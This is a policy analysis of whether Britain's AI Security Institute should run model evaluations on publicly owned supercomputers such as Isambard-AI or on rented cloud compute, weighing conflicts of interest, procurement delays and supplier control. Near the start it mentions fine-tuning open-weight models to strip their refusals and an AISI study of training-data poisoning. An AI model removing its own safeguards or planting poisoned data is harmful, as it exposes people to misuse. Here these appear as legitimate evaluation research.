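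The roadmap dates from Keir Starmer's government, but its successor also wants to reduce dependence on other countries. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Yet the October 2026 budget included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have promised £200 million in credits, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The government evidently does not see reliance on developers as a reason to refuse their help. The budget also gave AISI a further £120 million, which it could presumably spend on either kind of compute.

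### What an evaluator can do on its own hardware

Owned hardware would let an evaluator do five things without asking a cloud company or a developer:

- Host open-weight models. The evaluator can run any model whose weights it has obtained, for as long as it likes.
- Fine-tune them. It can, for example, train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, to find out what a criminal could do with it. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service may well block such training.
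- Study their internals. Researchers can record the numbers a model computes between prompt and reply, and change them to see what happens. A developer's interface usually returns only the reply.
- Keep test questions on its own disks, where neither the developer nor a cloud company holds a copy.
- Repeat a test years later. For this it has to save the weights, the software and the exact settings, and keep a machine that can still run them.

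Repeating an old test is hard even on public machines, because they also wear out. An evaluator that wanted to repeat a 2026 test in 2032 might find that Isambard-AI was gone and that the old software did not run on its replacement. But the evaluator would have some say in when the public machine was retired, whereas a cloud customer has to accept the company's timetable.

An evaluator can do most of this on rented GPUs, as CAISI did when it hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro. With publicly owned compute, a cloud provider cannot cut off the evaluator's access, but the evaluator may still need permission from whoever runs the public machine. Heim and Anderljung recommended more review for users who want more public compute, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore riskier. A university might reasonably question a plan to remove a model's safeguards on a computer that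 hundreds of other projects share.

AISI has already used Isambard-AI for work of this type. Hazell reports that AISI used it to study data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. AISI ran the study jointly with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, so an AI developer was still involved in the research even though the machine was public.

### An unannounced test of an open-weight model

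Suppose that a company releases an open-weight model without warning, and AISI wants to find out how well it can carry out cyberattacks before the company knows about the test. AISI has published results of this kind. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It does not say whose machines it used. If it used its share of Isambard-AI, such a test would probably go as follows:

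1. AISI downloads the weights from a public website. The website could block its account or remove the files, and the developer could make users register first, which might give the test away. Once AISI has a full copy, neither company can take it back.
2. AISI copies the files to Isambard-AI and starts a job. Public bodies control the queue, but the 2024 design kept administrators' accounts in AWS. If it still does, Amazon could lock out the people who maintain the machine.
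3. AISI loads the model onto several GPUs. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory just to run, according to Heim and Anderljung, or about two bytes per parameter. The GPUs also need Nvidia's CUDA software. Nvidia could not easily disable an installed copy, but it could refuse to supply a newer version that the model required.
4. AISI builds the sandboxes that hold the target computers. If it puts them on public machines, no cloud company can refuse. If it leaves them on AWS, where they probably run now, Amazon could suspend the account and stop the test.
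5. Inspect, AISI's own software, gives the model its tasks and records what it does. No company has to agree to this.
6. AISI grades the attempts. If it uses Claude to mark longer answers, Anthropic could refuse the requests. An open-weight grader on Isambard-AI would need no developer's permission.
7. AISI compares the model with closed ones. A developer could refuse to let AISI run new tests on its models, leaving AISI with whatever scores it had already collected on the same tasks.
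8. AISI publishes the result. It needed no access agreement with the developer, so it has no promise to let the developer see or delay the report.

An evaluator that rented everything would need its cloud company's cooperation from the second step to the sixth. With public machines and an open-weight grader, it could do without a cloud company almost entirely, provided that Isambard-AI no longer relies on AWS for sign-in. It would still depend on Nvidia, but Nvidia's software is a less immediate threat to a test already under way. Owned hardware would not help with comparing open models to closed ones. AISI's finding that open models were four to seven months behind depended on scores for closed models.

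### Whether the argument carries over to evaluators

Few of these authors had government evaluators in mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write about AISI, but they focus on its access to models and advise relying less on testing before release. The British government's plan covers AISI briefly but is mostly about science and growth. Heim and Anderljung wanted outside experts to be able to examine powerful models, which is close to an evaluator's job, but they were thinking mainly of academics. The Stanford authors wrote for universities, while Hazell and TechRadar's columnist were worried about British companies.

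The academic case is largely that universities cannot match what companies spend on compute. That argument does not carry over well to AISI, which describes its resources as substantial. The Stanford paper's point about a company's veto over research does not carry over well either. Facebook could dismiss its employees' findings because it was their employer, an authority Amazon does not have over a customer.

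The argument about national control applies better to evaluators, but only for some tests. A foreign government or company could cut off a British evaluator's access to rented machines, and owning machines would protect it from that. Ownership would not protect the evaluator's access to a closed model, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed.

Independence probably matters more to an evaluator than to an academic. Other academics can often check a published experiment by repeating it on different machines. An evaluator keeps many of its questions secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole test and have to trust the institute that ran it. They have more reason to trust it if no company with a stake in the result controlled the machines.

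Evaluators also need to start much faster than academics do. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered researchers between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours and gave them a month to apply, after which independent experts would judge each proposal partly on its scientific ambition. AISI's lightest tests take at most two weeks. If AISI had to use the same process, it would still be waiting for computing time when its results were due, so the case for public ownership depends heavily on the government keeping its promise of a separate share.

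## The case for renting from commercial clouds

Speed is the main argument for renting. Much of an evaluator's work arrives just before a developer releases a model, and the evaluator may have only a week or two to finish it. Suppose an evaluator needs 500 GPUs for two weeks, four times a year. If it bought them, it would have no use for them in the other 44 weeks, whereas it could rent them for 168,000 GPU-hours each time and then return them. A shared public machine also avoids the idle weeks, because researchers' jobs fill them, but someone has to interrupt those jobs whenever a new model arrives.

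In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government expected the cloud to give the AIRR "burst capacity", or extra machines for short peaks. The government had researchers in general in mind, but AISI's demand probably peaks more sharply than theirs because developers decide when to release the models it tests.

The argument assumes that the cloud company has spare GPUs when an institute needs them. A contract doesn't guarantee this, since the start-up that waited three months for GPUs already had one. An institute can reserve machines, but then it pays for them even when they are idle, much as an owner does. Sandboxes are easier to rent at short notice because they mostly need ordinary processors.

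### New processors

Cloud companies usually offer new chips before a government can install them. The full Isambard-AI in Bristol opened almost two years after the government announced it. Eight months later, CAISI was renting B200 GPUs, which are a generation newer than Isambard-AI's chips. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers in the year to November 2026, according to Salmon, and Dawn, the older AIRR machine in Cambridge, fell from 92nd to 117th.

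The first part of the next large public supercomputer is not due to start work until early 2028, and the rest is due in the 2029/30 financial year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to spend £750 million on the machine, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited organisations to host it.

However, governments can buy quickly when they add to an existing site. In January 2026 ministers promised £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring, using one of AMD's latest chips, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. The result appears to be Zenith, which researchers could use by November. An evaluator can also run most models on older chips if it has enough of them, though the tests may take longer.

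### Ready-made security

Large cloud companies sell isolation, access control and logging as standard services, and they already hold the security certificates that governments usually ask for. A public host may not hold these certificates. DSIT was willing to consider hosts without two common ones, ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus, for its new supercomputer if they had a credible plan to obtain them by December 2028, months after the first part of the machine should have started running.

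Britain's armed forces trust a large commercial cloud provider with sensitive material. Google won a £400 million contract to build a "sovereign" cloud for the Ministry of Defence, according to Voice&Data's *UK MOD taps Google Cloud for sovereign cloud platform*. The Army is also moving work onto Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that can run on a customer's premises, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Army support for integration and maintenance of edge, computation and storage capabilities* (2026).

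These contracts are weaker evidence for evaluators than they look, because the Army is not testing Google's products. A security certificate is a good sign that a company can keep intruders out, but an institute testing Gemini would also worry about Google itself. The standard services also take work to set up, and AISI still needed to hire an engineer to design its controls on AWS.

### Britain's attempt to rent cloud capacity for the AIRR

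The British government has spent nearly two years trying to add rented machines to the AIRR. The effort began with DSIT's *Expanding the AI Research Resource request for information* (2025), which invited cloud companies and others to describe what they could offer. The government then planned a contract worth £214.4 million before VAT (£250 million with it), roughly what it had promised for Isambard-AI.

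In September 2025, DSIT planned to hire one cloud provider, which would reserve a core of capacity for the AIRR and supply more if required (*AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, 2025). In a second notice that December, DSIT was also willing to accept a broker using several clouds. It wanted users to have "timely access to the latest, most advanced hardware" and to be able to exceed their baseline capacity on demand.

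By February 2026 DSIT had decided to use a broker. According to its *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026), a single "managed service provider" would subcontract to a range of cloud companies and connect their machines to the portal AIRR users already have. The broker would also forecast demand, report on usage and manage security. It could use its own cloud "where appropriate", which might tempt it to keep work that another company could do better.

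| Date | Step | Planned start of contract |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | DSIT asks companies for information | – |
| July 2025 | The government promises to start buying cloud compute | – |
| September 2025 | DSIT plans for one cloud provider, with a tender in November | 16 March 2026 |
| December 2025 | DSIT considers one cloud or a broker | 18 May 2026 |
| February 2026 | DSIT chooses a broker | 23 June 2026, to March 2029 or 2030 |
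| July 2026 | DSIT still describes the cloud service as a future addition | – |

The government does not appear to have awarded the contract by December 2026. DSIT limited the competition to companies on an existing framework (a list of suppliers the government has already vetted), so it could have held it without advertising it widely. But in November the AIRR's official page, *AI Research Resource*, listed only Isambard-AI and Zenith as available to users.

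Payments to advisers also suggest a slow process. DSIT hired Red Oak Consulting for £95,700 to help prepare the tender documents in February and March 2026 (Contracts Finder, *AIRR Cloud Procurement Technical Advice*, 2026). It then paid the firm £515,100 to work until the end of June on a purchase still described as "upcoming" (Contracts Finder, *AIRR Programme Lead and Design*, 2026). An undated entry on the tender-tracking site Stotles, *AIRR Programme Lead and Design Support*, lists a further extension at £498,300, partly for "refinement of cloud procurement activity".

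Cambridge got its new AMD chips during this time, so renting is not always faster for a government. It is fast for a customer that already has a contract. AISI probably has one with AWS, so speed is a better reason for it to stay with AWS than to wait for the AIRR's cloud service.

### The credit pilot of July 2026

The government moved much faster with a small pilot. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) invited small and medium-sized British companies to apply for up to £400,000 each in cloud credits. Applications opened on 17 July and closed a week later, and the government expected to set up the successful projects in August. It aimed to choose about 20 projects, at a cost of up to £8 million. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, would hand out the credits and lend software engineers to projects that needed them.

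Applicants could state a preferred cloud company, but the government would tell only successful applicants which providers it had approved. That may not matter much to a start-up, but if AISI rented machines on the same terms, outsiders could not check whether the company hosting a test owned shares in the developer.

### Who may supply the service, and whether AISI may use it

None of DSIT's three notices limits suppliers by nationality or by their ties to AI developers. They give the United Kingdom as the contract's location, but they don't require the data to stay there. DSIT may have put such conditions in the tender documents, which it has not published.

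The UK government seems unlikely to restrict suppliers by nationality. It told Parliament on 8 June 2026 that it buys on value for money, security and performance "rather than the nationality of suppliers" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It does favour British companies elsewhere. On 2 December it announced the first winners of a £180 million scheme to buy technology from British AI firms (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*). It also ruled out foreign sites for its new supercomputer.

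AISI could probably use the cloud service. DSIT wanted it to serve "public bodies" as well as researchers and small companies, and AISI's guaranteed share of the AIRR could include the rented machines. However, the notices do not mention AISI, and it could not have applied to the July pilot, which was open only to small and medium-sized companies.

### Whether several suppliers remove the conflict

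A customer with several cloud providers can leave one that raises its prices or treats it badly, so each provider has a reason to behave well. The US Air Force buys cloud services this way. In early 2026 it signed contracts worth $581.3 million with AWS and $88 million with Oracle, according to Washington Technology's *Oracle books $88M Air Force Cloud One contract* (2026). It had also hired Leidos for $455 million to design the system and run shared services. Some of that work would be necessary with a single cloud, but the sum suggests keeping several clouds working together is expensive.

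Being able to switch suppliers solves only part of an evaluator's problem. If Amazon threatened to suspend AISI's account, AISI could continue its tests on a second provider, provided it had already set up its sandboxes there. But the conflict of interest would remain if the second provider also had a stake in the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic, so an institute testing Claude on any of the three would be relying on a company with something to gain from the result.

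An institute has more choice of cloud when it tests other models. It could test Gemini on Azure, or OpenAI's models on Google Cloud, since Google has no known stake in OpenAI. It would then rely on a competitor of the developer, which might prefer a bad result. A competitor is arguably safer if the public mainly fears a lenient test, but the developer would have grounds to complain.

Using two suppliers could also help an institute detect interference. It could run a sample of its tests on both AWS and Azure. If one company had tampered with its machines, the scores might differ by more than they normally vary between runs. This would not catch a company that only read the test questions, and two companies would store the questions instead of one.

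The AIRR's broker would make some of this easier, but only if AISI could choose the cloud for each test. DSIT wanted a range of clouds to meet "diverse workload needs" but did not say who would choose among them. A broker that sent each job to the cheapest available machine could easily put a test of Claude in an Amazon data centre. The broker would also be a new single supplier and would keep its own record of what AISI ran and when.

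### Smaller GPU-rental companies

Companies that specialise in renting out GPUs might offer a way around the big three. Nebius, a Dutch company, agreed in June 2026 to install 22 megawatts of AI computing equipment in Harlow, Essex, for ten years, according to Kao Data (2026), which owns the site. DSIT expects its £750 million supercomputer to need 20 to 30 megawatts when complete, so this one site could be about as large as the government's next flagship machine. The Harlow site is part of Nebius's £1.7 billion investment in Britain, and some of it will run a service for open-weight models, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Nebius selects Kao Data for UK AI deployment*. AISI could rent GPUs there to host such models itself, or pay Nebius to run them.

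The rental companies also have ties to AI developers, though. When CoreWeave listed its shares in March 2025, it disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. By September 2025, OpenAI had agreed to buy up to $22.4 billion of CoreWeave's services. Nebius announced a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17.4 billion that same month, and one with Meta worth about $3 billion in November. Nvidia had invested in both rental companies. Their mix of customers may have changed since 2025, but these contracts are so large that Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta probably still matter a great deal to the companies' finances.

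Selling to a developer creates a weaker conflict of interest than owning part of one. Nebius does not become more valuable each time a Microsoft model does well in a test, and a customer with a long contract cannot easily leave over a bad result. But Nebius has a strong reason to keep Microsoft happy when the contract comes up for renewal, and if GPUs run short, a government institute with a small account is unlikely to get them first.

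An institute could reasonably use a rental company with less mature security to run an open-weight model on published questions, since there would be little to steal. It would probably have to run its more sensitive tests on one of the big three cloud providers.

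## The case that public compute moves the dependence to other suppliers

Some critics think the choice between owning and renting compute matters less than it seems, because large technology companies profit from both. A government that stops renting from AWS and builds a supercomputer still has to buy processors from Nvidia or one of its few rivals. A public programme without enough machines of its own ends up allocating time on machines owned by others. These critics have written mostly about the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and university research, and only some of their objections apply to a government evaluator.

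### Who contributes to the NAIRR

The task force that studied Stanford's idea for a research cloud recommended starting with a pilot, and President Biden then ordered one, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot in January 2024. By September 2025, 14 federal agencies and 28 private companies and organisations were backing it, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*.

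Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described the contributions to the pilot in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). Government agencies offer time on their supercomputers, and some, such as the Department of Energy, also offer data sets. Companies offer things like free use of a model for a limited number of researchers. Marketplace put the pilot's whole budget at $140 million, while Davies and Vipra counted $110 million from companies and the government. Neither total shows how much each company gave.

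The partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Government Executive (2026), and Anthropic also took part. Myers West said some companies had specified which kinds of researchers or research they would support. A developer could use such a condition to exclude research that tries to break its model's safeguards, though she did not report that any had done so.

### The NAIRR's funding and legal status

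Congress has not given the NAIRR a permanent legal basis. President Trump revoked Biden's order, but the NSF continued the pilot, and Trump's AI Action Plan later supported it, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*. The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September 2026 the NSF set up an operations centre to turn it into a lasting programme. The pilot had by then supported more than 800 research projects.

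According to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center and will receive $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, which would buy very little computing power. The operations centre's job is to build a single website for users, train them, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply the machines.

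The NSF is taking a similar approach with a $100 million programme, announced in August 2026, for up to ten regional hubs. It will pay for coordination and training, while universities, states, charities and companies pool resources to provide the compute. The system still includes publicly run machines, and the Texas centre is responsible for a large new one. But an expanded NAIRR will depend heavily on what its partners choose to contribute. The full version of the plan would cost $2.6 billion, which only Congress could provide.

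In spring 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. The House version had been in committee since March 2025, MeriTalk reported in January 2026 in *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The programme still lacked permanent status in September, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the House Science Committee had approved eleven AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress sits in January 2027.

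The bill might give CAISI a claim on NAIRR resources, because it would create AI testbeds alongside a joint project with CAISI's parent body. But CAISI would probably not get the best resources. Ellen Zegura, an NSF official, said in January 2026 that her agency could not expect to afford the most powerful systems and would aim for "one level down", according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*.

### Critics of the plan

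The AI Now Institute and Data & Society asked the government to reconsider the NAIRR before the government had built any of it. Their *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021) argues that for years to come only the large technology companies could build and maintain enough computing power. These companies also own the software and tools researchers use. The government would therefore have to license the NAIRR from them. They would receive public money, researchers would depend more on their products, and regulators would find them harder to restrain.

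The groups pointed out that the plan's supporters mostly agreed with them about who would supply it. Stanford's John Etchemendy had said a government supercomputer centre would be "obsolete within a few years". A former Google chief executive chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which also backed the plan, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. She said that even the CIA rents its AI infrastructure from Amazon. She and her colleagues wanted the NSF to fund scholarships and neglected fields of research instead, and to stop companies from jointly funding its research institutes. They also wanted more federal money for auditing companies' AI systems, which is close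 to what CAISI now does.

They were largely right about the NAIRR, which relies on the companies they named, but too pessimistic about public machines in general. Isambard-AI was fully open in Bristol four years after their submission. Etchemendy's warning looks overstated too, since the machine fell only a few places in the world rankings in the year to November 2026.

Google and IBM replied that no company would have a monopoly if the NAIRR used several clouds. Andrew Moore, then director of Google Cloud AI, said in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR* that none of the large AI companies thought one firm should be the only provider. IBM recommended a mix of public and private systems, with continuing oversight of how people used them.

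This reply does not quite address the critics' objection, which was to a handful of companies controlling AI research. Contracting with all of those companies does not reduce their control. The reply is even weaker for an evaluator, because the three largest cloud providers all have a stake in Anthropic.

In 2024, Myers West expected most of the money for a full NAIRR to go to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and through them to Nvidia, whose chips they buy. A government that builds its own machine would still pay Nvidia, but directly.

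For an evaluator, however, who can affect the test matters much more than who gets the money. AISI's purchases would barely change Nvidia's size or power. If Nvidia could not interfere after delivering the chips, AISI would have gained its independence even if the critics were right about the subsidy.

### What an owned machine still needs

The British government's *AI Research Resource* describes the AIRR as a partnership with public bodies, universities and five companies: AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia. It lists no hyperscaler. All five companies make hardware, and the owner of a public machine depends on companies like them in several ways.

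The most important dependence is on the suppliers of processors. Nvidia and AMD, which designed the AIRR's chips, can each decide whom to serve first when chips are short. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said that cloud providers were sold out and that customers were fully using even its older GPUs. The US government can also intervene through its controls on exports of advanced chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of those controls.

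A public supercomputer also needs a supplier to build thousands of processors into one machine. HPE did this for Isambard-AI, supplying the cabinets, the cooling and the network that joins the nodes. Another company could probably replace a broken power supply, but it would have more trouble fixing a fault in HPE's network, which large jobs need to run across many nodes.

The machine then needs software from the chip maker, such as Nvidia's CUDA and the driver that lets the operating system use the GPU. Nvidia could refuse to supply new versions, and an old driver may contain security holes that only Nvidia can properly fix.

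Finally, the owner of a machine with more than 5,000 GPUs should expect to replace failed ones regularly, and usually buys a maintenance contract for this. The contract may also let the supplier's engineers connect to the machine remotely. An institute with secret test questions on the disks would want to know exactly what those engineers can access.

### Nvidia's other interests

Nvidia is less neutral than a supplier that only sells chips, because it has invested in Anthropic and makes its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. If AISI tests a Nemotron model on Isambard-AI, it uses chips and software from the model's developer.

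Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion purchase in September 2026 and promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web. It is unclear whether the sale has closed.

The deal matters particularly to evaluators of open-weight models because Hugging Face's records can show which accounts downloaded a model and when. If Nvidia could see those records, it might learn that AISI had started to examine one of Nvidia's models before AISI told anyone. An institute can protect itself by downloading models through an account that does not reveal its name. It can also check its copy against a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) if the developer publishes one elsewhere.

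Many programs that load and run open-weight models also use Hugging Face's free software. Nvidia could change future versions to work better with its own chips, but it could not withdraw the versions people already have.

Nvidia may want open-weight models in general to do well. Its largest customers, the hyperscalers, are designing chips to compete with it, and Meinhardt and colleagues think its sales to governments and telephone companies are partly an attempt to find other buyers. Such buyers often want models they can run themselves. If AISI's tests persuaded governments to restrict powerful open-weight models, Nvidia could lose some of that business. But Nvidia also sells chips for running closed models and owns part of Anthropic, so a bad result for open models would not hurt all of its interests.

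Judged by the same standard as cloud companies, Nvidia has a motive to influence some evaluations. Its ability to do so depends on how much control it keeps over a machine after selling it.

### Who runs the world's data centres

A government can have a data centre on its own soil without controlling it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how common this is. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres or supercomputers. They then checked the sources by hand and recorded who operated, paid for and supplied each project. Their data cover 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the US, up to the third quarter of 2024.

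Few of the projects reported how many GPUs they had, so the researchers used money as a rough measure of computing power. The projects were worth $360 billion in all.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operator, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
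| Other foreign operator | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The operator matters because a government can give orders to its own companies even when they work abroad. The researchers combined their figures with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the US. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the US government has a possible legal claim over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of the world's capacity.

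That number is less certain than it looks, because the researchers found no operator for more than a third of the investment, some of the projects may never open, and China publishes little about its own. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have turned up more state-backed projects than a general search would have. Still, American companies ran about three-quarters of the investment for which the researchers could identify an operator, and only a large error would reverse the result.

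Isambard-AI compares well on this measure because a British public university runs it, but its hardware is no different from the others'. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose GPUs they could identify.

### Sovereignty as a product

The companies now sell products meant to reduce governments' dependence on them. Meinhardt and colleagues, who work at the Stanford institute that first proposed the NAIRR, examined the main "sovereignty" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. They concluded that the products give governments more control over their data and infrastructure but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence".

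Nvidia sells complete data centres, which it calls AI factories, with the chips, network and software already chosen. The researchers found them in 25 countries by June 2026, often run by the national telephone company. The buyer runs the machines and keeps its data in the country, but switching to AMD or Intel later would be expensive because the buyer would have to rewrite much of its code.

The hyperscalers offer three kinds of sovereign cloud. In the simplest, the hyperscaler still runs everything but adds technical limits on where data goes and who can read it. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which suggests that the US government could issue one. In the second, a local company runs the cloud with the hyperscaler's technology. S3NS in France, for example, uses Google's technology but is mostly owned by the defence company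 Thales. The strictest kind runs on separate machines with no connection to the hyperscaler's wider network. The researchers place infrastructure that AWS has built for British intelligence agencies in this group.

The simplest version would help an evaluator little, because the company with a stake in the result would still operate the machines. A local operator would be better if it had no such stake. A disconnected cloud could come close to an owned supercomputer in daily use, but the institute would still need the hyperscaler for updates, and some researchers doubt that these systems are as isolated as sellers claim.

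OpenAI offers countries access to its models, sometimes from data centres on their own territory, but does not let them inspect or change the underlying systems. Sovereignty projects can also fall through. By July 2026, OpenAI had shelved a large data centre project in Britain.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare such arrangements to the 20th-century concessions that gave British and American oil companies control over land in the Middle East. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies come to sell one. The comparison fits a hyperscaler's data centre abroad quite well, but it fits Isambard-AI badly because the companies that supplied the machine do not run it.

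### What a seller still controls after delivery

Meinhardt and colleagues mostly ask whether a country could do without a supplier in the long run. An evaluator also has to ask whether the supplier could affect a test this month. A company that has sold a machine has far less power to do that than a cloud company, which manages its customers' machines every day.

Suppose AISI is testing a Nemotron model on Isambard-AI and Nvidia wants the test stopped. Nvidia has no customer account to suspend, and the university controls who can log in. Nvidia could refuse to replace broken chips, but a test that needs a few dozen GPUs could use others. It could withhold the next version of CUDA, but that would not affect a model that already runs. It would also risk its reputation with every other government that buys its chips, and such sales reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

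| Form of control | Does it end at delivery? | Likely effect on a test under way |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the order, raising the price or delaying delivery | Yes, until the owner wants more machines | None |
| Export controls on the hardware | Mostly, though spare parts may need a licence | None |
| Repairs and replacement parts | No | Little at first, then a slow loss of capacity |
| Drivers, security fixes and other updates | No | None for a model that already runs, but the next one may not |
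| Remote access for the supplier's engineers | No, if the contract allows it | Possibly serious, unless the owner can block it |
| Location checks or locks in the chips | No, if the chips have them | Depends on the design |

Richardson and colleagues draw a similar distinction from the US government's side. They regard export controls on chips as its most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, and data centres as a way to regulate computing power already in place, for example by having operators keep records or enforce rules on their customers. A government that buys chips and runs them itself is still exposed to export controls, but Washington has no American operator to instruct.

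A chip seller regains its power over the buyer when the machine wears out. If AISI relied entirely on Nvidia hardware and Nvidia would not supply a successor to Isambard-AI, AISI would have to move its tests to another kind of chip. It would have years to do so, whereas a cloud customer might have days. The AMD chips in Cambridge weaken the threat further, because AISI could regularly run some of its tests there to find out which parts of its code work only on Nvidia's chips before it has to move.

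Even if Nvidia never made a threat, an institute might still soften a report because it worried about its next order. This seems less likely than with a cloud company, because AISI does not buy the supercomputer itself. But AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which pays for such machines and wants to attract technology companies to Britain. Brandi Geurkink, who leads a coalition of independent technology researchers, told Tech Brew that government-funded compute needs safeguards against the government's interests as well as companies'. Public ownership does not provide those safeguards, and AISI would need them most when testing a model from a British company that the department had supported.

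Sellers may also gain more control over machines they have delivered. In late 2026 members of Congress were considering adding parts of the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. As introduced in 2025, the act would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Nvidia has separately announced that it will make some overseas cloud companies check where its chips are. Both measures are meant to stop smuggling to China, and a location check by itself cannot stop a test or reveal its questions. But if a maker could disable its chips remotely, it could stop a test much as a cloud company can. Isambard-AI's chips predate any location-check requirement, but the supercomputer that Britain plans to open in 2028 could be subject to one.

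## What a cloud provider can see, refuse or switch off

Unlike Nvidia, a cloud company keeps running the machines it supplies, and the disks stay in its own building. In its published terms, AWS promises not to read a customer's files for its own purposes, but it keeps broad rights to suspend an account, and some of its rules would forbid ordinary safety tests if it enforced them literally. These terms only partly support what people who favour renting tend to assume, which is that the company neither looks at its customers' work nor interferes with it.

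### What the provider can see

Suppose AISI rents 64 GPUs from AWS for two weeks to test how well an open-weight model can hack, and puts the sandboxes on ordinary rented machines. AWS would learn some things just by running the service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and drew on interviews with six of them. It found that providers routinely record who the customer is, what hardware it orders, how long it uses the hardware, and how much power and network capacity a cluster takes. Some also record how busy each processor is. By design, providers cannot normally keep or inspect the customer's code and data.

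The table applies this to AISI's test. The entries on networks, files and memory follow from AWS's terms and from how encryption works.

| Layer | What AWS sees by default | What it could see with effort or under a legal order | What AISI can hide by encrypting with its own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and billing | Who logs in and from where, machines ordered, hours used | The same, in more detail | Nothing |
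| Processors | Power use, traffic between machines, sometimes how busy each GPU is | Probably whether the job is training or inference, perhaps the type of model | Nothing |
| Network | Which outside addresses the machines contact, when, and how much they send | The contents of unencrypted traffic | The contents, but not the addresses |
| Stored files | Names, sizes, dates and tags | The contents, if AWS can use the keys | The contents |
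| Memory in use | Normally nothing | Questions, weights and replies, if someone copied the memory | Nothing, without confidential computing |

Billing records alone could reveal a lot about AISI's testing. If AISI doubled its compute order a week before Anthropic released a model, someone at Amazon who knew the release date could guess that AISI was testing that model. Network addresses would show which developer's interface AISI was using to test a closed model.

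A provider can learn less from processor records. Heim and colleagues describe software that used measurements of more than 3,000 jobs to identify, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs a job was using. Researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so jobs in a real data centre would be harder to identify. A provider would also have to look at a customer's code or data to tell whether the customer had run a particular evaluation. AWS could probably work out that AISI was running a large language model, but not what AISI asked the model or how the model scored.

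In the standard agreement that AWS updated in June 2026, it promises not to access or use customers' content except to maintain or provide the service or to obey the law. But in its service terms, AWS does not count names, tags and access rules as content, so the promise would not cover a storage folder's name, such as "claude-bio-prerelease". AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of such labels, and AISI could easily use code names.

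AWS also promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data tied to its account, to compete with the customer's products. This promise helps a start-up more than it helps AISI, which has no competing products. An evaluator would want a promise that nobody who manages Amazon's stake in Anthropic, or works on Amazon's own models, can see the evaluator's usage records.

Stored files are well protected if AISI encrypts them before uploading and keeps the key outside AWS. If AISI keeps the key in AWS's own key service, it has to trust AWS's software not to misuse it. In either case, the rented machine has to decrypt the questions before giving them to the model, so they are temporarily unencrypted in the memory of a computer that AWS controls.

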